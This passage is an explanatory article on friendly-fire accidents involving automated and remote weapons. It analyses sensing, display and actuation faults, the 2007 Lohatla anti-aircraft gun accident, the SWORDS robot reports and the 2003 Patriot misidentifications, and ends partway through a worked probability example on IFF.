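# Friendly fire from automated weapons: faulty sensing, faulty displays and faulty actuation

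## The path from sensor to shot, and where it can fail

Friendly fire, also called fratricide, is an attack that hits one's own or allied forces by mistake. It is much older than automation. In November 1758, two detachments of the British army, one of them under George Washington, met at dusk in fog near Loyalhanna, Pennsylvania. They apparently took each other for French, and the firefight killed 13 to 40 men, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress.

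Radars now find many of the targets, software labels them, and motors point the gun. This allows accidents that Washington's men could not have had. A crew may fire a working weapon at friendly forces because its screen is wrong, as when US Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003. A weapon may also hit its own crew when every screen is right. In 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers on exercise at Lohatla, South Africa, though nobody had mistaken them for the enemy. A remedy for one kind of accident may do nothing for the other. For example, better identification of aircraft will not stop a gun that turns by itself, nor will a steel stop on the gun's mounting help a crew that is looking at a false target.

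### One engagement, step by step

The Office of Technology Assessment divided an attack into four stages: detection, classification, the decision to attack, and the attack itself. Eight steps better describe an attack by a weapon that has a computer and motors between the person and the barrel. The example here is an invented gun that guards an airfield against drones. Its radar stands on a mast, its crew sits in a cabin a hundred metres away, and one of the base's own helicopters is returning.

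The radar first has to *detect* the helicopter, but it may miss it or pick up birds or an echo from a hillside instead. Software then joins successive echoes into a *track*, the running record of one object, with a number, a position, a speed and an identity label. If a drone crosses the helicopter's path, the software may swap their track numbers or merge both objects into one track with a speed that belongs to neither. Next, software or a person has to *identify* the track. This includes classification, which assigns the track to a type such as helicopter or drone, and IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that a friendly transponder answers with a code. A missing answer does not prove that the target is an enemy, since a friendly transponder may be broken or hold the wrong codes. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, question-and-answer systems sort targets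 into friends and unknowns, and some other method must find the enemies among the unknowns. An error in detection, tracking or identification is a sensing fault, which gives the weapon a wrong picture of its surroundings.

The console must then *display* the result. An indication fault occurs when a display, lamp, lever or readout shows the operator a false state, or hides that the state is unknown. For example, a screen might keep showing the helicopter's last position after the radar has lost it, with no sign that the position is old. If the software misclassifies the helicopter and the screen accurately shows that label, the fault is in the sensing. The crew sees a false picture in both cases, but an engineer would look for the two faults in different places.

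A person or a program must *decide* whether to fire. This decision can be wrong even when the equipment works perfectly, because it depends on the rules of engagement, which determine how a crew treats a target it is unsure of. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasted two cases. In wartime, Navy fighters defending an aircraft carrier treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or harmless, because a single attacker that gets through can cripple the ship. Forces defending a wide area wait for positive evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because another layer of defence will get a chance at any intruder they let pass. If a friendly aircraft fails to answer an IFF challenge, the carrier's defenders could therefore shoot it down where forces defending a wide area would hold fire.

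The decision becomes a *command*, an electrical signal from the cabin to the gun. A damaged cable may lose or garble it, and a short circuit may produce a firing signal that nobody sent. The gun must then *move and fire*, and also stop. An actuation fault occurs when a weapon moves, fires or keeps firing in a way that does not match the operator's command. Interfax-Ukraine's *SBI on MiG-29 crash* (2026) describes a possible example. In October 2026, Ukraine's State Bureau of Investigations named the unintended firing of a guided missile as one possible cause of the loss of a MiG-29 fighter that August. Expert examinations have yet to confirm it.

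With a guided missile, this step lasts until impact, and the missile keeps sensing after the crew has decided to fire. A Patriot missile flies towards a calculated meeting point, takes corrections by radio and near the end follows the target with its own radar, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. In February 1991 an aircrew fired a HARM, an American missile that homes on radar transmitters, at a proper target. After launch, the missile failed to acquire that target and locked onto a US radar, wounding two soldiers.

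Finally, the gun must *report back* where it is pointing, whether it is loaded and whether it has stopped. The crew bases its next decision on that report. If the report is wrong, this is again an indication fault.

### The command and the true state

What an operator has ordered a machine to do (its commanded state) can differ from what the machine is doing (its actual state). Operators confused the two during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding a relief valve open had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, but it had stuck open, and it drained cooling water for more than two hours. The chemical engineers' institution IChemE lists the lack of an indicator for the valve's position among the root causes, and adds that a "command to close" signal is no adequate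 substitute.

The airfield gun can have the same defect. Suppose the crew orders the barrel to point due east, and the readout in the cabin simply repeats that order. It will show east even if the motor has jammed or the barrel is swinging towards the cabin. Only a separate sensor on the barrel can reveal such an actuation fault. The most useful thing the console could then show is the difference between the ordered and measured bearings.

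The Haddam Neck nuclear plant in Connecticut had the opposite problem later that year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Instrument Failure Causes Opening of PORV and Block Valve* reports that a light source failed inside a pressure controller, which then reacted as if the pressure were too high. The controller opened a relief valve and the second valve meant to isolate it. Both valves still responded correctly to signals, so the operator was able to close them by overriding the controller's signal after a small drop in pressure. A sensing fault can thus move heavy machinery without any actuation fault, and one failed part can defeat two barriers at once.

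There are four possible cases if we consider only whether the crew's picture of the situation is accurate and whether the weapon responds correctly to their commands. The examples are invented and all concern the airfield gun.

| | The weapon follows the command | The weapon departs from the command |
|---|---|---|
| **The display is right** | The screen shows an enemy drone. The crew fires and the gun hits the drone. | The screen shows the barrel swinging away from the drone towards the cabin. The crew releases the trigger and the gun keeps firing. |
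| **The display is wrong** | The screen labels the returning helicopter a drone. The crew fires and the gun hits the helicopter. | The readout shows the barrel parked in a safe direction. It has drifted towards a refuelling team, and a short circuit fires it. |

A supervisor watching the drone engagement in the first cell has nothing to correct and only needs to stay ready. When the barrel swings towards the cabin, the supervisor can see the danger at once, but can stop the gun only with a control that bypasses the broken part, such as a switch that cuts power to the motors and the firing circuit. There may also be very little time to use it.

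In the case of the mislabelled helicopter, the gun still responds to commands, so refusing to fire is enough to prevent the accident. The difficulty is finding a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on the false label. An episode from the 1991 Gulf War, involving tanks under full human control, shows how someone can find one. A US unit had radio confirmation that all of a neighbouring unit's vehicles were behind it, and it had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks crossing its front when two more vehicles appeared on the same course. A gunner noticed in his thermal sight the hot wheels typical of American infantry fighting vehicles and called out to hold fire.

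The refuelling team is in the worst position. The supervisor in the cabin has no warning, and the gun is not responding to commands from the cabin anyway. The team's only protection is a physical limit on the gun's movement, or someone outside who can see the barrel and reach the power switch.

### How much the machine decides

On a manual weapon, a person aims and fires directly. On a remote-controlled weapon, a person still decides where to aim and when to fire, but cables, software and motors carry out those decisions. A supervised weapon selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. An unsupervised weapon does the same with nobody able to stop it. Sensors, displays and actuators can all fail on a remote-controlled gun, which does not select targets, so a runaway gun is not evidence that software selected the people it hit.

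Supervised weapons have been in service for decades. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found that most weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves were defensive, worked under human supervision, and were meant to fire on their own only when a person could not react in time. The one offensive type they knew of was the loitering weapon, which circles over an area looking for a target. People set its search area, flying time and permitted target categories beforehand. The survey is nine years old, and its account of what armies field is more dated than its categories.

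A single weapon can also operate at several levels of automation. Under the US Army manual that Brookings cites, Patriot crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which the system detects and tracks targets but a person decides when to fire. Against ballistic missiles and missiles that home on radars, the operator may choose automatic mode and usually does. The classification step therefore also determines how much control the operator has. If the software mistakes an aircraft for one of these missiles, it puts the aircraft in a category where automatic fire is normal.

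The word "autonomous" has two meanings here. In debates about AI, it describes a machine that uses its sensors and programming to perform a task without human intervention. In air-defence reports, an autonomous battery is one that works without contact with its headquarters, though its crew may still make every decision. The British inquiry into the 2003 loss of a Tornado jet listed autonomous operation of the Patriot battery among the causes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay, but a person still launched the missile. The two meanings overlap in practice because a crew that cannot ask anyone outside has little to rely on except its own computer.

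Official language can mislead in a similar way. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of the three jets in March 2026 to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests missile batteries. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that the suspected shooters were one or more Kuwaiti fighter pilots.

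### How common friendly fire is

Military writers long put friendly fire at about two percent of casualties, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that figure too low in every case with good data. In casualty surveys from the Second World War and Vietnam, friendly fire accounted for about 10 to 24 percent. Steinweg, in *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide*, used medical records from most twentieth-century conflicts and arrived at 10 to 15 percent. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 35 of 148 American combat deaths, or 24 percent, and 72 of 467 wounded.

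These percentages depend heavily on what is counted. One wartime doctor's survey of his battalion in New Georgia and Burma attributes 16 percent of deaths to friendly fire if weapons accidents are included, and 13 percent under the US Army's later, narrower definition. For the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) attribute 6 of 33 British deaths and 19 of 139 American deaths to friendly fire, but those totals include accidents and natural causes. The shares are 6 of 14 and 19 of 109 if only deaths from enemy and friendly fire are counted. In Gaza, MPR News' *Friendly fire and accidents have killed a lot of Israeli soldiers* (2024) attributed 36 of 188 Israeli deaths to friendly fire and accidents combined. Data that Israel National News published in 2025 listed friendly fire separately, at 31 of 451 deaths.

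Counting incidents instead of deaths gives a somewhat steadier picture. In *Friendly fire, historical analysis, and why database size counts*, Syms (2008) calculated the number of known British incidents per day that a battalion-sized unit spent in the field. The rate was 0.08 for the Falklands in 1982, 0.23 for Kuwait in 1991 and 0.07 for Iraq in 2003, compared with about 0.1 for a sample from Normandy in 1944. Syms concluded that human error matters more than technology. However, the Kuwait rate is three times the Iraq rate, and two of the three recent figures are based on 20 incidents each.

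None of these counts separates automated weapons from the rest. Syms's catalogue of about 2,600 events sorts them by setting, such as land against land. Accident records can give just as little detail. The US Navy's safety data describe the jet that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down in December 2024 as "struck by friendly fire", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight*. Gadsden and Outteridge report that analysts found 200 causal issues in ten well-documented incidents and put only five under equipment or technology. This is some evidence that machinery is seldom the main problem, although the sample is small and the sorting was a matter of judgement. Their four-nation research group also adopted a definition that requires a deliberate attack on a supposed enemy, which would exclude a gun that fired on its own crew without a command.

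The list of American incidents from 1991 allows a rough check. A Maverick missile that malfunctioned after launch from an aircraft killed seven Marines, and an artillery shell that burst too early killed a soldier. People had decided to fire in both cases. These eight deaths were nearly a quarter of the 35 in total, and would count as accidents under the narrowest definition. Four entries involve HARM missiles, which home in on transmitters, though two of these are only suspected. The four entries include one death and three wounded.

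## Guns that move or fire without being told to

A heavy gun stands on a turntable. A small gear traverses the gun, meaning it turns it left or right, by running around a large toothed ring in the base. On many mounts, a crew member can drive that gear by cranking a handwheel or by using a motor. The motor can follow a fast aircraft, while the handwheel works without power and is good enough for a stationary target.

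The two drives must not act together, because the motor would spin the handwheel in the gunner's hands. A selector lever therefore moves a clutch inside the gearbox, connecting one drive and disconnecting the other. The crew can see the lever but not the clutch, and the two may be linked by only a short shaft and a small metal pin.

A servo loop usually controls the motor. This circuit keeps comparing the bearing that the crew has ordered with the bearing that a sensor measures on the mount, and it runs the motor to remove the difference. The simplest rule is:

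turning speed = K × (ordered bearing − measured bearing)

K is a constant that the designer chooses. If K is 2 per second and the crew of the invented airfield gun orders a turn of 30 degrees, the gun starts turning at 60 degrees a second, slows to 10 degrees a second when 5 degrees remain, and settles on the ordered bearing.

A separate circuit controls firing. In a typical design, the gunner's trigger or pedal closes a switch, which sends current to an electromagnet that pulls back a catch called the sear. This releases the bolt, which loads and fires a round. In a gas-operated cannon, gas from each shot drives the bolt back for the next one. The gun keeps firing without any further signal until the sear catches the bolt again, the gun jams or the ammunition runs out.

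### How a mount runs away

If the pin between the lever and the shaft shears while the clutch connects the motor, moving the lever to "hand" won't move the clutch, and a stray signal to the motor will still turn the gun. The clutch might also stop halfway, with neither drive connected. Then nothing in the gearbox keeps the barrels from moving on a slope or under their own recoil.

A servo loop can run away even when every gear is intact. If the bearing sensor works loose and its reading stays 10 degrees short of the ordered bearing, the airfield gun keeps turning at a steady 20 degrees a second and does not stop at the ordered bearing. The result is worse if a technician swaps two wires so that the motor runs backwards. The gun then moves away from the ordered bearing, and the motor speeds up as the error grows. An error of 1 degree would grow to about 7 degrees in one second and to 90 degrees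 in two and a quarter seconds, provided the motor could turn that fast.

If the contacts of a relay in the firing circuit weld together, current keeps flowing and the gun keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. Cutting the electric power stops it. If the gun keeps firing because the sear is too worn to catch the bolt, cutting the power doesn't help, and the crew has to interrupt the ammunition supply. A gun can also fire with nobody touching the trigger, either because of a short circuit or because a very hot barrel sets off the round in its chamber.

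One such fault is enough to kill people. If the mount swings while a gunner is firing at a proper target, the shells go wherever the barrels now point, even though the command to fire was valid. The same faults are possible in naval guns and in remote weapon stations, which soldiers aim on a screen from inside a vehicle, because both use similar drives and circuits.

### Lohatla, 12 October 2007

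In October 2007, 101 Battery, part of a South African air-defence regiment, was taking part in the army's annual exercise Seboka at Lohatla, a training area in the Northern Cape. The battery was using eight Oerlikon Mk V guns, Swiss twin-barrelled 35 mm cannon that can track aircraft under the control of a radar and a computer. The regiment had begun its training there without ammunition, and 12 October was the battery's first day of live firing.

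The defence minister gave parliament the fullest official account four days later. According to Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, the guns stood 20 metres apart, all facing the same way, and the targets were on the ground 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. The crews could choose between two modes. In electric mode, the barrels move freely within safety boundaries set beforehand in the computer. In manual mode, the crew aims the gun at its target and then clamps the barrel in place. All eight guns were in manual mode that morning, so people, not software, had picked the targets and aimed the guns.

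Soon after firing began, the gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage. Technicians repaired it while the other seven kept firing, which Lekota described as normal drill. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung completely to the left and one barrel fired a burst. The burst hit the neighbouring gun first and then soldiers all along the line, killing nine and injuring 15.

Such a short burst could reach so many people because the guns stood in a line. Eight guns at 20-metre intervals make a line 140 metres long, and a gun at the end that turns 90 degrees points straight along it. Lekota's wording suggests that the gunner had resumed firing before the gun swung. If so, the fault was in the gun's movement, and at least the first shots may have followed a valid command.

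### Hundreds of shells, or eight

The first newspaper reports gave a different account of the accident. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a gun that swung "through 360 degrees like a high-pressure hose", sprayed hundreds of shells around a five-gun position, and emptied two 250-round magazines. According to the article, an officer went forward to help clear a jam, a shell went off by accident, and ammunition exploding in the magazines set the gun swinging and firing. The article said she then tried to shut the gun down but could not, because "the computer gremlin had taken over".

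Lekota's speech was supposed to replace this story with facts, but accounts of it differ on how many shots were fired and how quickly. The government's text gives 15 to 20 shots from one barrel "in under a second". Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quoted the minister as saying the same number were fired in one-eighth of a second. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, recalled the speech as describing eight shells in two seconds.

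The gun's published rate of fire, 550 rounds a minute for each barrel (about nine a second), is enough to test the accounts.

| Account | Shells | Time given | Time needed at the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosken and colleagues | 500, from two magazines | none | 27 seconds with both barrels |
| Lekota | 15 to 20, from one barrel | under a second | 1.6 to 2.2 seconds |
| Mail & Guardian | 15 to 20, from one barrel | one-eighth of a second | 1.6 to 2.2 seconds |
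| Engelbrecht | 8 | 2 seconds | 0.9 seconds with one barrel |

A burst of this size cannot have lasted only one-eighth of a second. A barrel can fire at most two shells in that time, and would have to fire at least 13 times faster than its published rate to produce the burst. Even the government's text describes faster fire than a single barrel can produce. Both barrels together could fire about 18 shells in a second, but Lekota specified one barrel.

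The numbers fit if we pair them differently. One barrel can fire eight shells in just under a second, or 18 in two seconds. It could also have fired eight in two seconds if the gun paused or if the two seconds include the time the gun spent swinging. Somebody may have changed "one-eighth" to "eight" when retelling the speech. Most likely, the gun fired 15 to 20 shells in about two seconds, since investigators can count spent cartridge cases afterwards and probably nobody timed the burst.

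The claim that the gun fired hundreds of shells does not fit Lekota's account. He said each magazine holds 137 rounds, so the gun could not have fired 500 without reloading, and emptying both magazines would have taken 15 seconds. The wounds also suggest that the gun did not spin in circles. The crews were facing north with the runaway gun to their east, and Lekota told parliament that the victims had all been hit from the right, some of them losing right hands or right legs, as would happen if the gun swept once across them from the end of the line. A two-second burst would also have given the officer very little time to struggle with the controls, though she may have reached the gun after it had stopped.

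Some reports mixed different versions of the event. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) reported that the gun fired for one-eighth of a second "before it ran out of ammo", which would be possible only if its magazines held a handful of shells in total.

### The suspicion of software

On the first day, a defence force spokesman spoke of a presumed mechanical problem, but his description of the gun as "computerised" attracted more attention. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, quoted a defence analyst who warned that if a computer error had caused the accident, investigators might never find the reason. It gave most of its article to Richard Young, an electronics engineer whose company had worked on two upgrade programmes for the country's air-defence artillery in the mid-1990s.

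Young could not believe that the fault was purely mechanical. During the firing trials for those upgrades, he said, he had seen a gun "go out of control several times". The trial team put a steel pole on each side of the weapon with a rope between them to keep it from swinging, but the gun eventually knocked the poles down. He had also heard that Oerlikon had warned against fully automatic control of this model. South Africa had automated its guns anyway, and an arms embargo meant it did so without Oerlikon's help. He suspected that the upgrades had reached service without proper testing.

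This testimony comes from one witness, ten years after the event, who had a commercial interest in the field. It is still useful evidence that the drive on such a gun could overpower an improvised restraint, but it is weaker evidence about the cause at Lohatla, because Young was describing trials of automated guns and the battery was firing in manual mode. Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident*, which drew on ITWeb's report, soon dropped this distinction and stated that the gun had been under fully automatic control when it killed the soldiers. Young had not said so, and the minister contradicted it.

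### What the inquiry found

The South African army suspended all firing of its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns, according to a ministerial reply published by People's Assembly. The soldiers' union wanted similar weapons withdrawn until independent ballistics experts had certified them (Sowetan, 2007). The defence force appointed a board of inquiry under a retired major general, Johan Jooste, to establish the cause and any criminal or civil liability, and to recommend ways of preventing another such accident (Mail & Guardian, *Investigation into military accident under way*, 2007).

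Lekota presented the findings to the press on 25 January 2008. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported a mechanical failure on gun 124, where "the interface between the hand-motor actuator selector level and the traverse gearbox broke". ("Level" is evidently a slip for "lever".) The interface links the lever that selects hand or motor drive to the gearbox that turns the gun. Engelbrecht added that the board and the police had both ruled out software and human negligence.

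The board's technical committee also learned that a pin had failed on a gun of this type in another country. Lekota said that the manufacturer had not reported the failure to South Africa or supplied instructions for correcting it and doing the maintenance it required. The manufacturer's account is missing, and Lekota did not know whether the company accepted responsibility. The press reports give no date for the foreign failure. The date matters because the army took its guns into service in 1991, during the embargo that Young mentioned, when a Swiss firm might have had no ordinary channel for sending a safety notice to Pretoria.

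Inspectors then found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns. Army Technology, reporting a later order for spare parts, identified them as spring pins and called the fault a design flaw. One gun in five is a very high rate for a part that can release the traverse when it fails, and it supports the board's view that gun 124 was not an isolated case. But the reports describe only one runaway, so a sheared pin was probably not enough by itself. Something else about gun 124 must have been different that morning, such as the position of the lever or a clamp that the technicians had opened during the repair.

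The pin may have been broken for some time. Lekota told parliament that another battery had completed the same exercise two days earlier, firing 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns. If those were the same eight guns, either gun 124 fired hundreds of rounds safely with a sheared pin or its pin sheared in the two days after that exercise.

The board recommended inspecting and servicing the guns before anyone trained with them again, and then training only without live ammunition. It also wanted the guns redesigned for safer handling and put through new operational tests before the army accepted them back.

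Outsiders could not check any of this against the evidence, because the board's report stayed secret. A week before the press conference, an opposition party was demanding its publication, and the minister's spokesman thought full release unlikely, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). A later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the report was complete. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, she replied that the matter was sensitive and that the chief of the defence force would brief her on the findings in person if she asked.

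### The missing end-stops

Young accepted that something mechanical had broken but disputed that nobody was to blame. He told Engelbrecht that, according to the information he had, the gun's end-stops, which physically keep a gun from turning outside a permitted arc, were not in place. Young said the stops on this mount would have blocked the swing and disconnected the electrical and hydraulic systems, and that fitting them should be standard procedure. Pieter Groenewald, the opposition spokesman pressing for the report, similarly argued that the broken pin was only one safeguard, because the gun also had fixed pins that limit where it can fire.

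Their argument is strong. A gun meant to hit targets straight ahead does not need to point at its neighbours, and a working stop would have protected them whatever had gone wrong in the gearbox. The evidence that the stops were absent is weaker. Young did not reveal where his information came from, and he had already been wrong about software, or at least at odds with the board. The findings that Lekota announced do not mention stops. If the stops were absent, it is hard to see how the board could have ruled out negligence without explaining who had decided to fire without them. Any explanation it gave is in the unpublished report.

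### Did the lever mislead the crew?

The broken part connected a lever that the crew could see to a mechanism that it could not. The lever may therefore have stood at "hand" while the gearbox was still connected to the motor. If so, the gun had an indication fault as well as an actuation fault, because the lever showed the crew the wrong drive. This is an inference from the location of the break. No published account states it, and the evidence for it is mixed.

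The ten sheared pins are the best support for this. Inspectors found them only after the accident, on guns the army had been using for 16 years. Either crews had noticed broken pins and nobody had acted, or nothing on the gun made a broken pin obvious. The second seems more likely, because a lever that moves easily and clicks into place can feel normal even when it is no longer attached to anything.

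The finding is also consistent with recoil turning the gun, if the broken link left the gearbox connected to neither drive. A twin-barrelled gun that fires only one barrel recoils off-centre, and firing the left barrel alone would push the muzzles to the left. Lekota said that one barrel fired, but not which one. In this case the lever might have been just as misleading, but the motor would have played no part in the accident. A motor more easily explains a fast swing through 90 degrees, but none of the reports establishes what turned the gun.

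The word "manual" is also ambiguous. Lekota used it for a firing mode in which the crew clamps the barrel, but he did not mention the position of the selector lever. The clamp should have held the gun in position under either explanation, and the public findings do not explain why it didn't. The technicians may have opened it to work on the gun, or the motor may have overpowered it, as the gun in Young's trials overpowered the poles.

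In electric mode the computer kept the barrels inside their boundaries, and in manual mode the clamp kept them still. If the controls were set to manual while the clamp was open and the gearbox was still in motor drive, the crew may have had neither protection. This is also an inference, and it assumes that the computer's boundaries did not apply in manual mode.

The public record does not show whether the Mk V had a lamp or readout for the selected drive, or whether it would have responded to the lever or to the clutch. It also does not show whether the motor had power, whether anyone moved the lever during the repair, or what the gunner's hands were doing when the burst began. The Three Mile Island operators had the same kind of problem with their valve light, but in that case investigators published what the panel had shown.

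### The SWORDS robots

A similar story about a smaller gun emerged six months after Lohatla. In the summer of 2007 the US Army sent three armed robots called SWORDS to Iraq. Each was a small tracked vehicle with an M249 light machine gun. A soldier drove, aimed and fired it through a remote terminal. Before the robots left, Magnuson reported in *First armed ground robot readied for deployment* that they had no autonomous control, and that officials were relying on two years of safety testing to ensure that they fired only on command.

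In April 2008 *Popular Mechanics* reported that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost at once. Its source was Kevin Fahey, the Army executive responsible for ground combat systems, who had told a robotics conference that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". He confirmed that no robot had fired when it should not have, and nobody was hurt. Within days, The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) went further than Fahey's quoted words, describing a robot that swivelled round and apparently tried to aim at the soldiers beside it.

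Both the Army and the maker then issued corrections through Danger Room, the defence blog of the magazine *Wired*. In Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), Fahey wrote that the robots were still deployed. Cynthia Black, a spokeswoman for the manufacturer Foster-Miller, called the tale of self-moving guns an urban legend. She then confirmed three uncommanded movements, all of them before the robot's safety certification in 2006:

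- A loose wire caused one, and the company afterwards installed redundant wiring on every circuit.
- A broken solder joint caused another, and the company now soldered each connection twice.
- In a test on a 45-degree slope, the robot ran for two and a half hours until its motor began to overheat. The robot switched the motor off to protect it, and slid back down the hill.

The third incident did not involve the gun, and no component failed. The motor protection worked and switched the motor off, but the motor was apparently all that held the robot on the slope, so the robot began to move. Cutting the power is therefore not always safe.

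Black's account and Fahey's conflict less than the headlines did. Fahey's e-mail denied that the Army had withdrawn the robots, but it did not retract his remark about the gun. Magnuson, a second reporter at the same conference, wrote in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that Fahey had said the turret had moved without a command, the gun had never fired independently, and "everybody lost confidence in it". Fahey blamed an urgent request from the field, which had rushed development without thorough engineering. The robots stayed in Iraq, but behind sandbags in fixed positions, and a Foster-Miller executive asked why one would not then just put the gun on a tripod.

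Accounts differ on what moved and when. Fahey spoke of the gun or turret. Years later, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the chassis had moved by itself at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before deployment. The robots deployed in 2007, but Black put all three incidents before the 2006 certification, so either there was a fourth incident or someone misremembered. The safety certification is not in doubt, because ARDEC, the Army's armament centre, described SWORDS in a briefing as its first armed unmanned vehicle to receive a safety confirmation.

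If a robot's operator is already shooting, as the gunner at Lohatla seems to have been, one uncommanded turn is enough to make it fire at its own side. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* says that a robot would need a long series of malfunctions to point the wrong way and fire, which is true when the robot is standing idle.

The first reports continued to circulate after they were corrected. In 2018, Stilwell still wrote in *The U.S. military kindly asks you to trust its death robots* that a software malfunction had made the robots aim at friendly targets, although the maker had named the causes ten years earlier as a wire, a solder joint and a hot motor.

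## Friendly aircraft identified as targets

In the spring of 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C that were on their way home. The launchers and missiles worked, but software and crews had misidentified both planes as targets. At Lohatla, by contrast, the gun hit soldiers whom nobody had taken for a target.

Patriot's task in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. It could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It had no general task of shooting down aircraft, so a battery that followed its orders could hit one only after mistaking it for a missile. Two kinds of evidence help to distinguish aircraft from missiles: whether the object answers a radio challenge, and how it flies.

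### How IFF works

An IFF system consists of two radios, an interrogator beside the radar and a transponder on the aircraft. On the invented airfield, the exchange with the returning helicopter would go as follows:

1. The radar picks up the helicopter, and the interrogator sends a short group of pulses in its direction.
2. The transponder receives the pulses and recognises from their pattern which kind of reply they call for.
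3. The transponder sends a coded reply without any action by the pilot.
4. The interrogator measures the reply's direction and delay, so that the software can attach it to the right track.
5. The software compares the reply with the valid codes in its memory. If they match, it labels the track a friend. If the code is wrong or no reply arrives, the track stays unknown.

Each kind of challenge is called a mode. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists five modes, which can work in parallel or alone. Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, uses an unencrypted code, while Mode 4 is encrypted.

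An enemy who overhears an unencrypted code can copy it. In an encrypted mode, both radios hold the same secret key, which the forces change regularly. The transponder answers only if the challenge decodes correctly, and the right answer changes with each challenge, so replaying a recorded answer does not work. However, if a friendly aircraft still carries an old key, its transponder cannot decode the challenge and does not answer.

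Crews also have to load codes at the battery. Patriot crews normally received them over a data link from headquarters, according to McCarthy's 2013 MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems*. Without the link, a crew had to obtain the codes some other way and type them into tables on the console.

A track may therefore stay silent for many reasons other than hostility:

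- **On the aircraft:** the transponder has failed or lost power, the crew has switched it off, or it holds an old key.
- **Between the two radios:** the aircraft's own body blocks the antenna during a turn, a hill is in the way, or the replies of two aircraft overlap.
- **At the battery:** the interrogator has failed, nobody has loaded the codes, or the software attaches the reply to the wrong track.
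- **Nowhere:** the track is false, and there is no aircraft to answer.

The crew's screen may look the same in all these cases, and a real missile would be silent too.

### How software recognises a missile

Patriot's computers calculate each object's altitude, speed and trajectory to distinguish aircraft from missiles and one type of missile from another, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). The crew sees the result as an icon. The Ministry of Defence adds that the lack of an IFF (identification friend or foe) reply is one of the criteria for classifying an object as a hostile missile.

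A simple rule of this kind shows how an aircraft can satisfy it. Suppose the airfield's software labels a track an anti-radiation missile if it meets four conditions (the thresholds are invented):

- It flies faster than 200 metres a second.
- It descends at an angle of more than 10 degrees.
- Its course passes within 2 kilometres of the radar.
- It has given no valid IFF reply.

A friendly jet with a failed transponder is returning to a runway just behind the radar. It flies at 230 metres a second and descends 45 metres each second, an angle of about 11 degrees. It meets all four conditions, so the screen shows it as a missile coming straight at the crew. Half a minute later the pilot levels off, the angle drops below 10 degrees, and the missile label disappears.

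The designer could protect the jet by raising the speed threshold to 400 metres a second, since many anti-radiation missiles fly much faster. But the software would then miss slower missiles, so the change is safe only if the designer knows which missiles the enemy has. A rule meant to recognise every country's missiles has to be loose, so more friendly aircraft will satisfy it.

The label also doesn't show how narrowly the track qualified. The jet passed the angle test by one degree but got the same icon as a missile in a vertical dive. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) calls Patriot's rules "brittle" because they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

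### What two tests can prove

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from a real battery. Of 1,000 tracks, 999 are friendly aircraft and one is a hostile missile. Friendly aircraft fail to answer IFF 2 percent of the time and match the missile profile, which here covers only how an object flies, 5 percent of the time. Missiles never answer IFF, and they match the profile 95 percent of the time. The two tests are independent, so a friendly aircraft that fails to answer is no more likely than any other to match the profile.

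About 20 of the 999 friendly aircraft fail to answer, and so does the missile, so a silent track has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5 percent, of being the missile. About one of the 20 silent aircraft also flies like a missile. A track that is silent and flies like a missile is therefore about equally likely to be a friendly aircraft or the missile, and the exact chance that it is the missile is 49 percent.

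The same result follows from a general rule:

odds of a missile after a test = odds before × (share of missiles with this result ÷ share of friends with this result)

Silence multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50, and a profile match multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. Together they multiply the odds by 950, so starting odds of 1 to 999 become 950 to 999, slightly less than even.

If nobody has loaded the battery's codes, it gets no reply from friendly aircraft either. A missing reply is then equally likely from a friendly aircraft or a missile, so the chance of a missile stays at 0.1 percent. A profile match raises it only to 1.9 percent. A crew unaware that the codes were missing would see the same screen as before and could think a missile about 26 times more likely than it was.

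| Assumptions | Chance of a missile after silence | After silence and a profile match |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5% | 49% |
| 10% of friends fail to answer | 1% | 16% |
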